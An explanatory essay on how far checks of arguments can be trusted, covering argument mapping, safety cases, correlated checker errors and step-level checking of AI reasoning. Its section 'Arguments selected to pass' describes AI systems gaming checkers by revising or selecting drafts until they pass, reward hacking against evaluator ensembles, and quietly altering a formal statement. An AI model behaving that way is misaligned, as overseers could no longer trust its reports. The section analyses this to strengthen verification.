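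Some research has no hypothesis to register. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson were testing a radio antenna when they picked up a faint noise they couldn't explain. It was radiation left over from the early universe. Registered reports allow unplanned analyses if the authors label them, but they are a poor fit for mainly exploratory work. Readers should treat a pattern found through exploration as a hypothesis to test on new data.

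A carefully planned study can also answer a question that is not worth asking. Some journals, such as *PLOS Biology*, judge the importance of the question at the first stage, while *Cortex* judges only whether the question is scientifically valid. In the nap study, reviewers could approve every detail of a test with word lists, even though the result might reveal little about whether naps help pupils learn history.

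The *European Journal of Parapsychology* introduced the first registered reports in 1976, long before mainstream journals adopted the format. Its reviewers could make sure that an experiment on telepathy was a fair test, but this did not make telepathy a promising subject.

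## Does drawing the structure of an argument help people judge it?

An argument map can represent any argument, including a moral or political one, whereas registered reports suit only questions that a new study can answer. Whoever draws the map has to decide what each claim is meant to support, a step that readers of ordinary prose can skip.

### What a map contains

This example is adapted from Twardy's *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking*. A city is considering whether to open a room where heroin users can inject under supervision. A supporter argues that the room would reduce overdose deaths, because such rooms have done so in other cities, and that it would keep used needles off the streets. An opponent replies that the room would attract drug dealers.

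```
1. The city should open a supervised injecting room.

   BECAUSE
     2. The room would reduce overdose deaths in this city.
          BECAUSE
            3. Such rooms have reduced overdose deaths in other cities.
            4. [This city is like those cities in the ways that matter.]
     5. [The city should open the room if it would reduce
         overdose deaths.]

   BECAUSE
     6. The room would keep used needles off the streets.
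     7. [The city should open the room if it would keep used
         needles off the streets.]

   HOWEVER
     8. The room would attract drug dealers.
```

Claims under the same BECAUSE form a single reason and support the conclusion only when taken together. A new BECAUSE at the same level starts a separate reason, meant to support the conclusion on its own. HOWEVER introduces an objection. Square brackets mark unstated assumptions that the mapper added.

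Twardy teaches two rules for finding such assumptions, both devised by Neil Thomason. Under the "rabbit rule", every meaningful term in a conclusion must appear in each reason for it, because nobody can draw a conclusion about rabbits from premises that never mention them. Claim 2 is about this city but claim 3 mentions only other cities, so claim 4 is needed to connect them. Under the "holding hands" rule, every meaningful term in a premise must appear again in another premise of the same reason or in the conclusion. "Socrates is a man" and "all elephants are mortal" together contain both terms of "Socrates is mortal", but they break this rule because "elephants" appears only once.

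Claim 4 is easy to miss, and it may be false. Suppose most users in the other cities had been injecting in parks and stairwells, but most here inject at home and would not travel to the room. Claim 3 would still be true, but it would no longer support claim 2, and the reason about overdose deaths would fail. The needles would then be the only reason left for claim 1, and claim 7 would look weak because the city could pay somebody to collect the needles. Claim 2 might still be true for some other reason, but the supporter has not given one.

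Twardy found that students' most common mistake was to draw premises that depend on each other as separate reasons. Anyone who did this with claims 3 and 4 would wrongly conclude that claim 2 still had some support after claim 4 failed. The students knew the rabbit rule by heart but kept breaking it for half the semester, probably because they filled in the missing premises in their heads. They easily spotted the same gaps in other people's maps.

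### Wigmore and Toulmin

Logic teachers drew diagrams of arguments in the nineteenth century. In 1913 the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore published a far more elaborate system for trials, in which a lawyer numbers every piece of evidence and charts how each one bears on the facts in dispute. Different symbols stand for testimony, circumstantial evidence and the other side's explanations, and other marks show how strongly the lawyer believes each item. Wigmore thought lawyers could use the chart to see what they believed and how they had reached those beliefs, but not to determine what they ought to believe.

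The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a simpler scheme in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). He thought formal logic was a poor model of how people argue in practice, and divided an argument into six parts. Applied to the injecting room, they are:

- **Claim:** the room would reduce overdose deaths here.
- **Data:** such rooms have reduced them in other cities.
- **Warrant**, which permits the step from data to claim: what works in similar cities generally works here.
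- **Backing** for the warrant: earlier health programmes copied from those cities worked.
- **Qualifier:** "probably".
- **Rebuttal:** unless most users here inject at home.

The qualifier and rebuttal allow for arguments that fall short of proof, and the warrant is usually the part the speaker leaves out. But labelling a warrant does not show whether it is any good. *Using Critical Questions to Evaluate Written and Oral Arguments* (2018) criticizes Toulmin's scheme for this, and instead teaches students to ask standard questions about each common type of argument. For an argument from similar cases, an obvious question is whether the cases differ in a way that affects the result.

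### Calculating which arguments survive

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung showed how to calculate which arguments in a dispute survive the objections to them. His method, abstract argumentation, disregards what the arguments are about and uses only a list of which ones attack which. Suppose the debate continues:

- **A:** The room would reduce deaths here, because such rooms did so elsewhere.
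- **B** attacks A: Those results don't apply, because a survey found that most users here inject at home.
- **C** attacks B: The survey is worthless, because it reached only people with a fixed address.
- **D** attacks C: The interviewers also visited hostels and people sleeping on the streets.

A set of arguments defends an argument if its members, between them, attack all of that argument's attackers. An argument with no attackers needs no defence. Dung's grounded extension is the set reached by starting with the empty set and repeatedly adding every argument that the current set defends, until there is nothing left to add.

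1. Nothing attacks D, so D goes in.
2. The only attacker of B is C, and D attacks C, so B goes in.
3. The only attacker of A is B, and neither B nor D attacks B, so A stays out. C stays out too, because nothing attacks D.

If F(*S*) is the set of arguments that *S* defends, then F(∅) = {D}, F({D}) = {B, D} and F({B, D}) = {B, D}, so the grounded extension is {B, D} and the argument for the room fails.

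Without D, the grounded extension would be {A, C} and the argument for the room would succeed. If C and D attacked each other, every argument would have an attacker, so no argument could be added at the first step and the grounded extension would be empty. The method is cautious and accepts neither argument when two simply contradict each other.

The calculation would give the same result if the interviewers had never visited a hostel and D were a lie. It also treats every attack as successful unless something defeats the attacker, so a bad objection can defeat a good argument if nobody answers it. Later versions add strengths or probabilities, but somebody still has to supply them. An argument map has the same limitation. Putting claim 3 in a box doesn't show that what it says about other cities is true.

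### Do people who learn mapping reason better?

Most studies of argument mapping test whether a course in it improves students' general reasoning. Van Gelder, Bissett and Cumming (2004), in *Cultivating Expertise in Informal Reasoning*, followed 232 students through a 12-week University of Melbourne course of mostly mapping exercises. Their average score on a 34-question critical thinking test rose from 18.8 to 22.4, which would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 79th percentile. The study had no control group, but the researchers estimated from other studies that students would have made three-eighths of this gain anyway.

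Twardy initially suspected that the results came from van Gelder's enthusiasm for his own invention. To test this, Twardy took over the lectures, with little teaching experience and unfamiliar material, and the students gained nearly as much. Enthusiasm therefore probably doesn't explain most of the gain. Twardy also compared the class with classes elsewhere, but those had different lecturers, materials and students.

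Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, studied 105 first-year students at Princeton who took a seminar between 2013 and 2017 in which they mapped arguments from philosophy papers. The researchers tested these students before and after the seminar with logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, and gave the same test to a comparison group of 56 other first-years. Many of the 56 had wanted to take the seminar but had not got a place. Separately, a grader who did not know which students had taken the seminar marked essays from both groups.

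| Study | Students taught mapping | Comparison group | Measure | Result, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gelder and colleagues | 232 | None | Critical thinking test | Gain of 0.80 |
| Twardy | About 135 | None of its own | Same test | Gain of 0.72 |
| Cullen and colleagues | 105 | 56 | LSAT questions | Gained 0.71 more than the comparison group |
| Cullen and colleagues | 15 | 44 | Essays | Scored 0.87 higher than the comparison group |

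None of these studies assigned students at random. In the Princeton study, the seminar students improved by 2.6 questions and the others by 0.5, but the others had started with somewhat higher scores and so may have had less room to improve. When Cullen and colleagues adjusted for starting scores, the seminar's advantage shrank from 2.1 questions to 1.5.

Cullen and colleagues criticise the reliability of the test that the two Melbourne studies used. They cite later research in which students took both this test and one with LSAT questions, and gained only a third as much on the LSAT questions.

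The estimated benefit of argument mapping depends on the comparison used. Van Gelder (2015), in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, pooled 26 before-and-after studies of mapping courses and found an average gain of about 0.7 standard deviations. He compares this with 0.34 for college courses in critical thinking generally. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023) reports a larger analysis of critical thinking teaching, which found an average gain of 0.39 in studies without a control group and 0.30 in randomised experiments. Most of the mapping studies also lacked a control group, so 0.39 is probably the fairer comparison. On these figures, mapping courses improve scores by roughly 0.3 standard deviations more than other courses, which is still worthwhile.

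But the gain may not come from the diagrams. The Princeton students had three instructors for a class of 15, spent more than five hours a week on problem sets, and received detailed feedback on each one. The comparison group had no training of any kind in analysing arguments, so the study can't separate the effect of the diagrams from the effect of the teaching, as Cullen and colleagues acknowledge. Van Gelder (2006), in *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains*, complains that outsiders who test his method usually fail to match his results because they leave out an essential ingredient, the most important of which, he says, is a great deal of practice. If he is right, students who practised just as hard on written outlines might do equally well.

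A large randomised trial could settle whether diagrams help people judge arguments, but in 2015 van Gelder wrote that nobody had run one. The evidence was not much better by 2025, when *Charting the field* (Chang, Lin and Hwang, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of argument diagrams in higher education. Of these, 34 were quasi-experiments and 26 had fewer than 50 participants.

A more important limitation for checking is that these studies measure whether a semester of mapping makes students better at answering test questions or writing essays. That is only indirect evidence of whether a map of a particular argument would help someone judge it.

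### Helping intelligence analysts

Intelligence analysts often have to judge arguments before anyone knows the answer. In 2016 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, set up a programme called CREATE to develop and test ways for groups to reason better. IARPA's *Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation (CREATE)* describes a plan for four and a half years of work led by four universities. The programme ended early, in February 2020.

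The University of Melbourne's SWARM project built an online platform where teams collaborate on a reasoned report. Van Gelder worked on it, but the teams wrote prose and did not have to draw argument maps. Hunt Lab's *Augmented Citizen Intelligence*, by a member of the SWARM team, states that teams of public volunteers outperformed professional analysts, but gives no figures. IARPA's *Intelligence Value* describes how, in spring 2020, about 100 researchers used SWARM to write a report for the Australian government on relaxing its COVID-19 restrictions, and finished it in three weeks. That shows the platform was convenient, but doesn't show whether the report's reasoning was sound.

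SWARM did produce useful evidence about how well people can judge written arguments. For *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (2023), Marcoci, Webb and colleagues collected 279 explanations that teams had written for their answers to problems with known solutions. Judges saw two explanations for the same problem and picked the one they thought was better justified, without being told which answer was more accurate. When the answers differed in accuracy, online workers picked the explanation for the more accurate answer 62% of the time, and people with experience teaching or researching reasoning did so 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

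The quality of an argument is therefore some guide to whether its conclusion is true, at least when experts judge it. However, the judges had also read the problem, so some may have solved it themselves and picked the explanation that matched their answer.

Analysts also use a table that works like an argument map, in a method called analysis of competing hypotheses, developed by the former CIA officer Richards Heuer. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The best explanation is the one with the least evidence against it. This is meant to stop analysts from collecting support for a favourite theory, since evidence that fits every explanation doesn't support one over another.

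Controlled tests have been disappointing. In 2008 Paul Lehner and colleagues reported that the technique reduced the tendency to favour an initial theory only among people with no experience of intelligence analysis. In a later experiment, Mandeep Dhami, David Mandel and colleagues randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts either to learn and use the technique or to work as they liked, on a task whose correct answer could be calculated from the probabilities. The analysts who used the technique were slightly less accurate than the others, and did not follow all its steps. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging several analysts' estimates did far more to reduce errors than the technique did.

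These experiments used short, artificial tasks, and the technique may be more useful in an investigation with hundreds of documents. But agencies adopted such methods well before anyone had shown that they work. According to *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a 2004 US law requires analysts to use structured techniques. Dhami and Careless (2021) object that these techniques are not based on evidence.

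### Would two people draw the same map?

A map is useful as a check only if it represents the argument the author made. Van Gelder writes that mapping a short text can be surprisingly difficult, even for philosophers. In 2013 the linguists Andreas Peldszus and Manfred Stede reported on 26 students who marked the structure of short texts after brief training. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the students scored about 0.4. Expert annotators later scored about 0.8 on similar texts. Training evidently helps a great deal, but these texts were only about five sentences long, and each had a clear main claim. Agreement on a long report would probably be lower.

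Unstated assumptions leave the most room for disagreement. Twardy's own map of the injecting room argument has eight claims, five of which Twardy supplied. One is that the rooms would have no other serious social harms. The map above lacks that premise, so the arrival of drug dealers appears as an objection to the whole proposal. In Twardy's map it would be an objection to that premise, and if it succeeded, the reason about overdose deaths would fail. Both readings are fair, but the opponent has to prove something different under each.

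Two people who map the same argument can compare their maps to see where their readings differ, which is harder to do if they have only read the prose and agreed with it. But a checker who sees only one map may mistake the mapper's choices for the author's.

### Safety cases and the loss of a Nimrod

Engineers use structured arguments for decisions with far higher stakes. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. Nuclear operators, railways and armed forces also use them, and some AI developers have begun to write them. Many are drawn as diagrams. The top claim, that the system is acceptably safe, divides into claims about individual hazards, each of which should be supported by evidence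 such as a test result.

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped during the refuelling and reached a very hot air pipe. The pipe's position had been a danger for decades. The aircraft's safety case, completed only the year before, should have identified this danger.

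Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his 2009 report. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared it for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. BAE had presented the work as complete, although it had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave traced the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which led people to treat the safety case as paperwork.

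The structure of the argument was reasonable. It was meant to list the hazards, show that each was under control, and conclude that the aircraft was acceptably safe. The evidence for the open hazards was missing, and anyone who read those entries could have seen that. But checking the argument's form would not have revealed the danger from the pipe. To find it, someone had to know the aircraft or inspect one, and ask what would happen if fuel leaked there.

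The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that the format itself is partly to blame, because engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. She would have them try to show that it is unsafe instead.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's was a bad one and does not discredit the method. Haddon-Cave largely agreed. He concluded that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the accident, and he recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand. His inquiry was also able to use the written record to establish who had left which hazards open.

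This is a good argument against abolishing safety cases, but it does not fully answer Leveson's objection. The customer and an independent adviser were both supposed to question the Nimrod's safety case, and both let it through. Haddon-Cave suggested calling such documents "risk cases", so that their authors would start by asking what could go wrong.

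## How much confidence does a passed check justify?

The Nimrod's safety case was badly flawed, yet both the customer and an independent adviser passed it. The confidence a pass justifies depends partly on the checker and partly on how likely the argument was to be good before the check.

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, half of them sound, and its reviewers never object to a sound one. If they flag 29% of the flawed papers, they will pass 500 sound papers and 355 flawed ones. A paper that passes then has a 58% chance of being sound (500/855), up from 50%. If the reviewers flagged 99% of the flawed papers, only five flawed ones would pass, and the chance would be 99% (500/505).

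In general, let *p* be the chance that an argument is good before anyone checks it, *f* the false alarm rate and *d* the detection rate for flawed arguments. The chance that an argument is good, given that it passed, is

*p*(1 − *f*) / [*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)].

The top line is the share of all arguments that are good and pass, and the bottom line is the share that pass. With no false alarms, the formula gives:

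| Chance that the argument was good beforehand | After passing a check with *d* = 0.29 | After passing a check with *d* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 92% |
| 50% | 58% | 99% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.9% |

A weak check barely changes readers' confidence, which therefore depends mostly on *p*, and *p* is hard to estimate. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) quotes Ralph Boas, a former editor of a journal that reviews mathematical papers, as saying that proofs are wrong "half the time". His remark makes 50% a less absurd starting point than it may look, though it was not a measurement.

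The formula also shows that a pass is no evidence that an argument is sound if the checker flags good arguments as often as flawed ones. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that most AI models accepted almost no flawed proofs when given a strict prompt. The researchers could not tell whether the models had found the errors or were rejecting most proofs, so they tested whether models could name the actual errors in 140 flawed proofs. Using a set of 12 prompts, the small model GPT-OSS-20B did so for 137. The researchers had tuned the prompts on the same 140 proofs, though for a larger model, so GPT-OSS-20B would probably do worse on new proofs.

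### Errors found and papers stopped

The 29% above is the share of planted errors that BMJ reviewers found in one test paper, but the formula requires the share of flawed papers they would stop. The test paper contained nine major errors, so a reviewer with an independent 29% chance of noticing each one would have a 1 − 0.71⁹ ≈ 95% chance of noticing at least one.

But a reviewer who notices an error may still let the paper through. At least 30% of the BMJ reviewers did not recommend rejecting that paper. If that counts as a pass, *d* was at most 70%, and a pass would raise a 50% chance to at most 77%. For a paper with a single fatal error, *d* could easily be 29% or lower.

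### When the argument for safety might be wrong

A conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is flawed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use a standard formula to take account of this. If X is the claim and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

The last part requires readers to decide how likely the claim would be if the argument were worthless. If a proof has a 58% chance of being sound, someone who would give the theorem a 50% chance without the proof should give it 79%, and someone who would give it 90% should give it 96%.

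The same formula can greatly change a very small risk. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and thinks that even then the chance of a catastrophe would be only one in 1,000. The overall chance is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or one in a million. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so it would hardly help if the report's authors refined their estimate to one in a trillion.

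One in 1,000 is probably too low a guess for the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of retractions, which suggests that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher than the retraction rate.

Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, in New York State, might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this analysis counted the survival of the Earth and the stars as evidence of safety, although people would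 observe the same thing in a dangerous universe where they had merely been lucky. After correcting the argument, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below one in a trillion per year. If they are right, the original analysis reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

Physicists have quoted much smaller numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, put the probability of the collider causing a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake in the physics must be far greater than that.

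One objection is that such doubts would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. A more serious difficulty is that they have to guess the chance of a catastrophe if the report is flawed. If they had guessed one in a billion instead of one in 1,000, the overall risk would have stayed at about one in a billion. The formula therefore can't replace the report's estimate with a better one, but it does show that readers need some reason independent of the report to think the catastrophe unlikely.

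### Long arguments

If each of *n* steps has an independent chance *q* of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The collider analysis took about 30 steps. Even with a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one mistake is 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the analysis reported. Viteri and DeDeo calculate in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (2020) that at one error per 1,000 steps, a proof with more than 700 steps is more likely than not to contain a mistake.

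This describes people, who make random slips, better than it describes proof-checking software. A kernel without a relevant bug is as reliable on the 17-millionth line of a proof as on the first.

David Hume argued in *Of scepticism with regard to reason* (1739) that even a proof gives us only a probability, because people misapply the rules of arithmetic, though the rules themselves are certain. A long sum is a series of additions of two numbers, so if we could be certain of each addition, we could be certain of the total. No merchant is certain of the total of a long column of figures, so we can't be certain of each simple addition either. On his account, once we have estimated how reliable we are, we must also allow for error in that estimate, then for error in the allowance, and so on. Each new doubt lowers our confidence, until "at last there remain nothing of the original probability".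 Hume did not think anyone could live by this argument. He took it as evidence that belief depends more on custom and feeling than on reason.

The regress does not work as he described it. Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020), in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, whose title quotes an earlier critic, point out that Hume seems to multiply probabilities when he should also add them. Suppose you add up the numbers from 1 to 1,000 and get 500,500. You are 90% confident in the total if your view of your own reliability is right, and 50% confident if it is wrong. If you are only 90% sure of that view, your confidence in the total falls to

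0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.86.

Another doubt of the same kind lowers it to 0.844. But each further doubt lowers your confidence by less, and it never falls below 5/6, the value of *x* that solves *x* = 0.9*x* + 0.5(1 − *x*). This calculation repeatedly applies the formula that Ord and colleagues use. With other numbers, further doubts can raise confidence. Millican objects more fundamentally, in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, that reason does not oblige anyone to keep repeating the doubt.

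Neither reply removes the problem of length, because the chance that 700 steps are all correct is still the product of the chances for each step. One remedy is to have the proof checked again, by its author and by others. Hume noted that a mathematician grows more confident each time he goes over a proof, and more confident still when his friends approve it. Another remedy is to argue for the conclusion in more than one way. At one error per 1,000 steps, a 100-step argument fails about 9.5% of the time, but two independent 100-step arguments for the same conclusion both fail only 0.9% of the time.

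Viteri and DeDeo think mathematicians rely heavily on this kind of redundancy. They analysed 48 machine-checked proofs as networks in which later steps reuse earlier ones by many paths. In their model of how people form beliefs, a reader who makes a mistake in 1% of steps still ends up more than 99% confident in most of the theorems. However, in the model a plausible conclusion also raises confidence in the steps that support it, much as in belief bias. Viteri and DeDeo acknowledge that a flawed proof might produce the same confidence, but they had no collection of flawed proofs to test. Their result helps explain mathematicians' confidence but doesn't show that it is justified.

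### Adding more checkers

Suppose an argument has a 50% chance of being sound, and three checkers each catch 90% of flawed arguments and raise no false alarms. If their misses are independent, only one flawed argument in 1,000 gets past all three, so passing all three raises the chance that the argument is sound to 99.9%. If they always miss the same arguments, three passes raise it only to 91%, the same as one pass. If 5% of flawed arguments contain a mistake that no checker of this kind can detect, the chance can't rise above about 95%, however many checkers pass the argument.

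Software engineers once hoped to make program failures independent by having separate teams write the same program and letting the majority decide each output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this by having 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide whether radar signals called for launching an interceptor missile. On a million random test cases, six programs never failed and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. Students at different universities had made the same mistakes. For example, more than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

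In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents. Of the 48 programs that passed a preliminary test, 27 never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected. Many agents had used the wrong circle in the same geometric calculation. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and with several companies' models, although none of the OpenAI Codex programs that passed the preliminary test ever failed.

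Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues present as strong evidence for the method. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all failures. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 cases, because at least two of their members shared a mistake. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain it would have given if the programs had failed independently.

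### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Researchers have found similar overlaps when AI models judge other models' answers. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the panel provides about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) both used this measure.

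| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: five small models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

The three leading models were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they all erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Using models from different companies made little difference, while mixing large and small models helped more. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones made the panel more independent and raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, though the three leading models in the table alone scored 93.3%. On a second set of questions, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for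 those three.

Kohli asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. On some of the 51 items, the majority view may itself have been wrong.

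That excuse applies less to questions of law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Most of this evidence concerns short answers rather than long arguments. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that ordinary AI checkers repeatedly accepted the same invalid proofs, so rerunning a checker is a poor substitute for the review by friends that Hume described. *QED* (2026), which describes a proof-writing system, reports that a model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, even when it checked them in a separate session. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that models won't disagree when they consistently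 make the same mistake, so looking for disagreement doesn't solve the problem either.

### Arguments selected to pass

A pass justifies less confidence when the author can run the check in advance and submit only work that passes. Suppose an AI system drafts proofs of a hard theorem, and only one draft in 1,000 is good. A checker that never rejects a good proof and catches 99% of flawed ones will pass the good draft and about ten of the 999 flawed ones. If the system submits one of those 11 at random, the chance that it is good is about 9%. A pass from the same checker justified 99% confidence when half of the arguments were good.

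If a system has already used the checker to choose which proof to submit, that proof is bound to pass when the checker is run again. Someone who sees only the submitted proof can easily misjudge *p* as a result. They give the proof a 50% chance because it looks plausible, run the checker and wrongly conclude that they can be 99% sure. To estimate *p* properly, they would have to know how many drafts the system had thrown away.

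A passed check justifies less confidence if the author revised the draft until the checker stopped objecting. Revision removes the mistakes the checker can detect and leaves the rest, so a detection rate measured on ordinary mistakes will be too high for those that remain. Knight and Leveson may have seen a mild form of this. Each student's program had to pass 200 random tests before entering their experiment, and a program that fails once in 1,000 cases has an 82% chance of passing all 200. About half of the faults that survived occurred in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove individual slips more easily than common misunderstandings.

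A panel of checkers gives only partial protection. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) considers AI systems whose outputs are selected to score well with several evaluators. Averaging the scores reduces the effect of mistakes that only some evaluators make, but not of mistakes they all make. An author who knows the checkers can also combine their separate weaknesses, as Kumar did with unrelated bugs in Lean's kernel and nanoda. Readers are safer if they hold back a check that the author could not run beforehand, provided it doesn't miss the same errors as the other checkers.

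Selection does no harm if the check never passes a flawed argument, because when *d* is exactly 1, the formula gives complete confidence however small *p* was. An AI system can therefore revise a Lean proof thousands of times until a sound kernel accepts it, and the theorem will be no less certain. But if the system may also revise the formal statement, it can end up with a valid proof of a different claim from the one it was asked to prove.

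## Can written AI reasoning be checked step by step?

AI systems write most of their reasoning in ordinary language, which a proof kernel cannot check. A checker can give the whole argument one verdict, or it can judge each step separately and identify the first faulty one. The second method, step-level checking, came from research on training AI models.

### Rewarding answers or rewarding steps

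Developers can train a model by rewarding it for a right final answer (an outcome reward) or for each correct step (a process reward). *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on grade-school mathematics. Both produced about the same share of right answers, but the model needed feedback on its steps, or an automatic imitation of that feedback, to learn to reason correctly. With the best methods, 3.4% of the solutions with right answers contained a reasoning error, down from 14% in the best earlier work.

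In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) used harder competition problems. They trained one model to predict whether a solution's final answer was right and another to judge each step, then had each model pick the best of many solutions to the same problem. The model that judged steps picked a solution with the right answer 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the other.

Their method needed about 800,000 labels on individual steps, collected as PRM800K. Researchers have since looked for labels that take less work to produce, and asked whether a model that learns to solve problems also learns to check solutions. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to solve 19,200 problems with an outcome reward. The model labelled every step correctly in 48.2% of test proofs before this training and 48.3% afterwards. The same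 number of training updates on PRM800K raised the figure to 60.3%.

### Finding the first bad step

A step-level checker splits the text into steps and lists what each one may rely on, such as the question, earlier steps and the rules of algebra. It then judges whether the step follows from these, and reports the first that does not. Suppose a question says that *x*² = 3*x* and asks for 2*x* + 1, and an AI writes:

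1. We know that *x*² = 3*x*.
2. So *x* × *x* = 3 × *x*.
3. Dividing both sides by *x* gives *x* = 3.
4. So 2*x* = 6.
5. So 2*x* + 1 = 7.

| Step | What it relies on | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question | Yes |
| 2 | Step 1 and the meaning of *x*² | Yes |
| 3 | Step 2, and the rule that we may divide both sides by any number except 0 | No, because nothing says that *x* is not 0 |
| 4 | Step 3 | Yes, if step 3 is right |
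| 5 | Step 4 | Yes, if step 4 is right |

The first failure is step 3. If *x* is 0, then *x*² = 3*x* still holds, but 2*x* + 1 is 1. The checker needs the rule about division to find this mistake but doesn't need an answer key. Steps 4 and 5 add no new mistake. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues count every step after the first failure as incorrect, while other test collections count only the faulty steps.

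Whether step 3 is valid also depends on the context. If *x* is the side length of a square garden, it can't be 0, so the step is valid. A checker that overlooks this unstated fact will wrongly flag the step, while one that assumes unstated facts too readily will miss real gaps.

False alarms build up in long arguments. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of good steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject 63% of sound 100-step proofs. If it rechecks each flag and withdraws nine in ten false ones, it will reject about 10%.

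### Twenty-one research proofs

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* describes a test on 21 proofs that experts had classed as valid or invalid. An AI that read each proof as a whole caught eight of the ten invalid ones. The two it missed contained false but rigorous-looking claims about mathematical subjects the model didn't know well.

The step-level checker must expand each step into a fuller derivation. If a step uses a theorem from elsewhere, the checker must cite it precisely or prove it. Every step starts as "open". The checker marks it "verified" if the expansion succeeds, and "flawed" only if it can point to a specific error, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem. It rechecks the supposed error before rejecting the proof. It also rejects a proof if it resumes work five times in a row without making progress on the open steps.

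This checker rejected all 10 invalid proofs, but also 3 of the 11 valid ones. One of these relied on a certain group being "linear". Specialists in that field take this for granted, but the general definition doesn't require it, and the checker did not add the assumption. This is the same difficulty as with the side of the garden, except that here only a specialist would know the missing fact.

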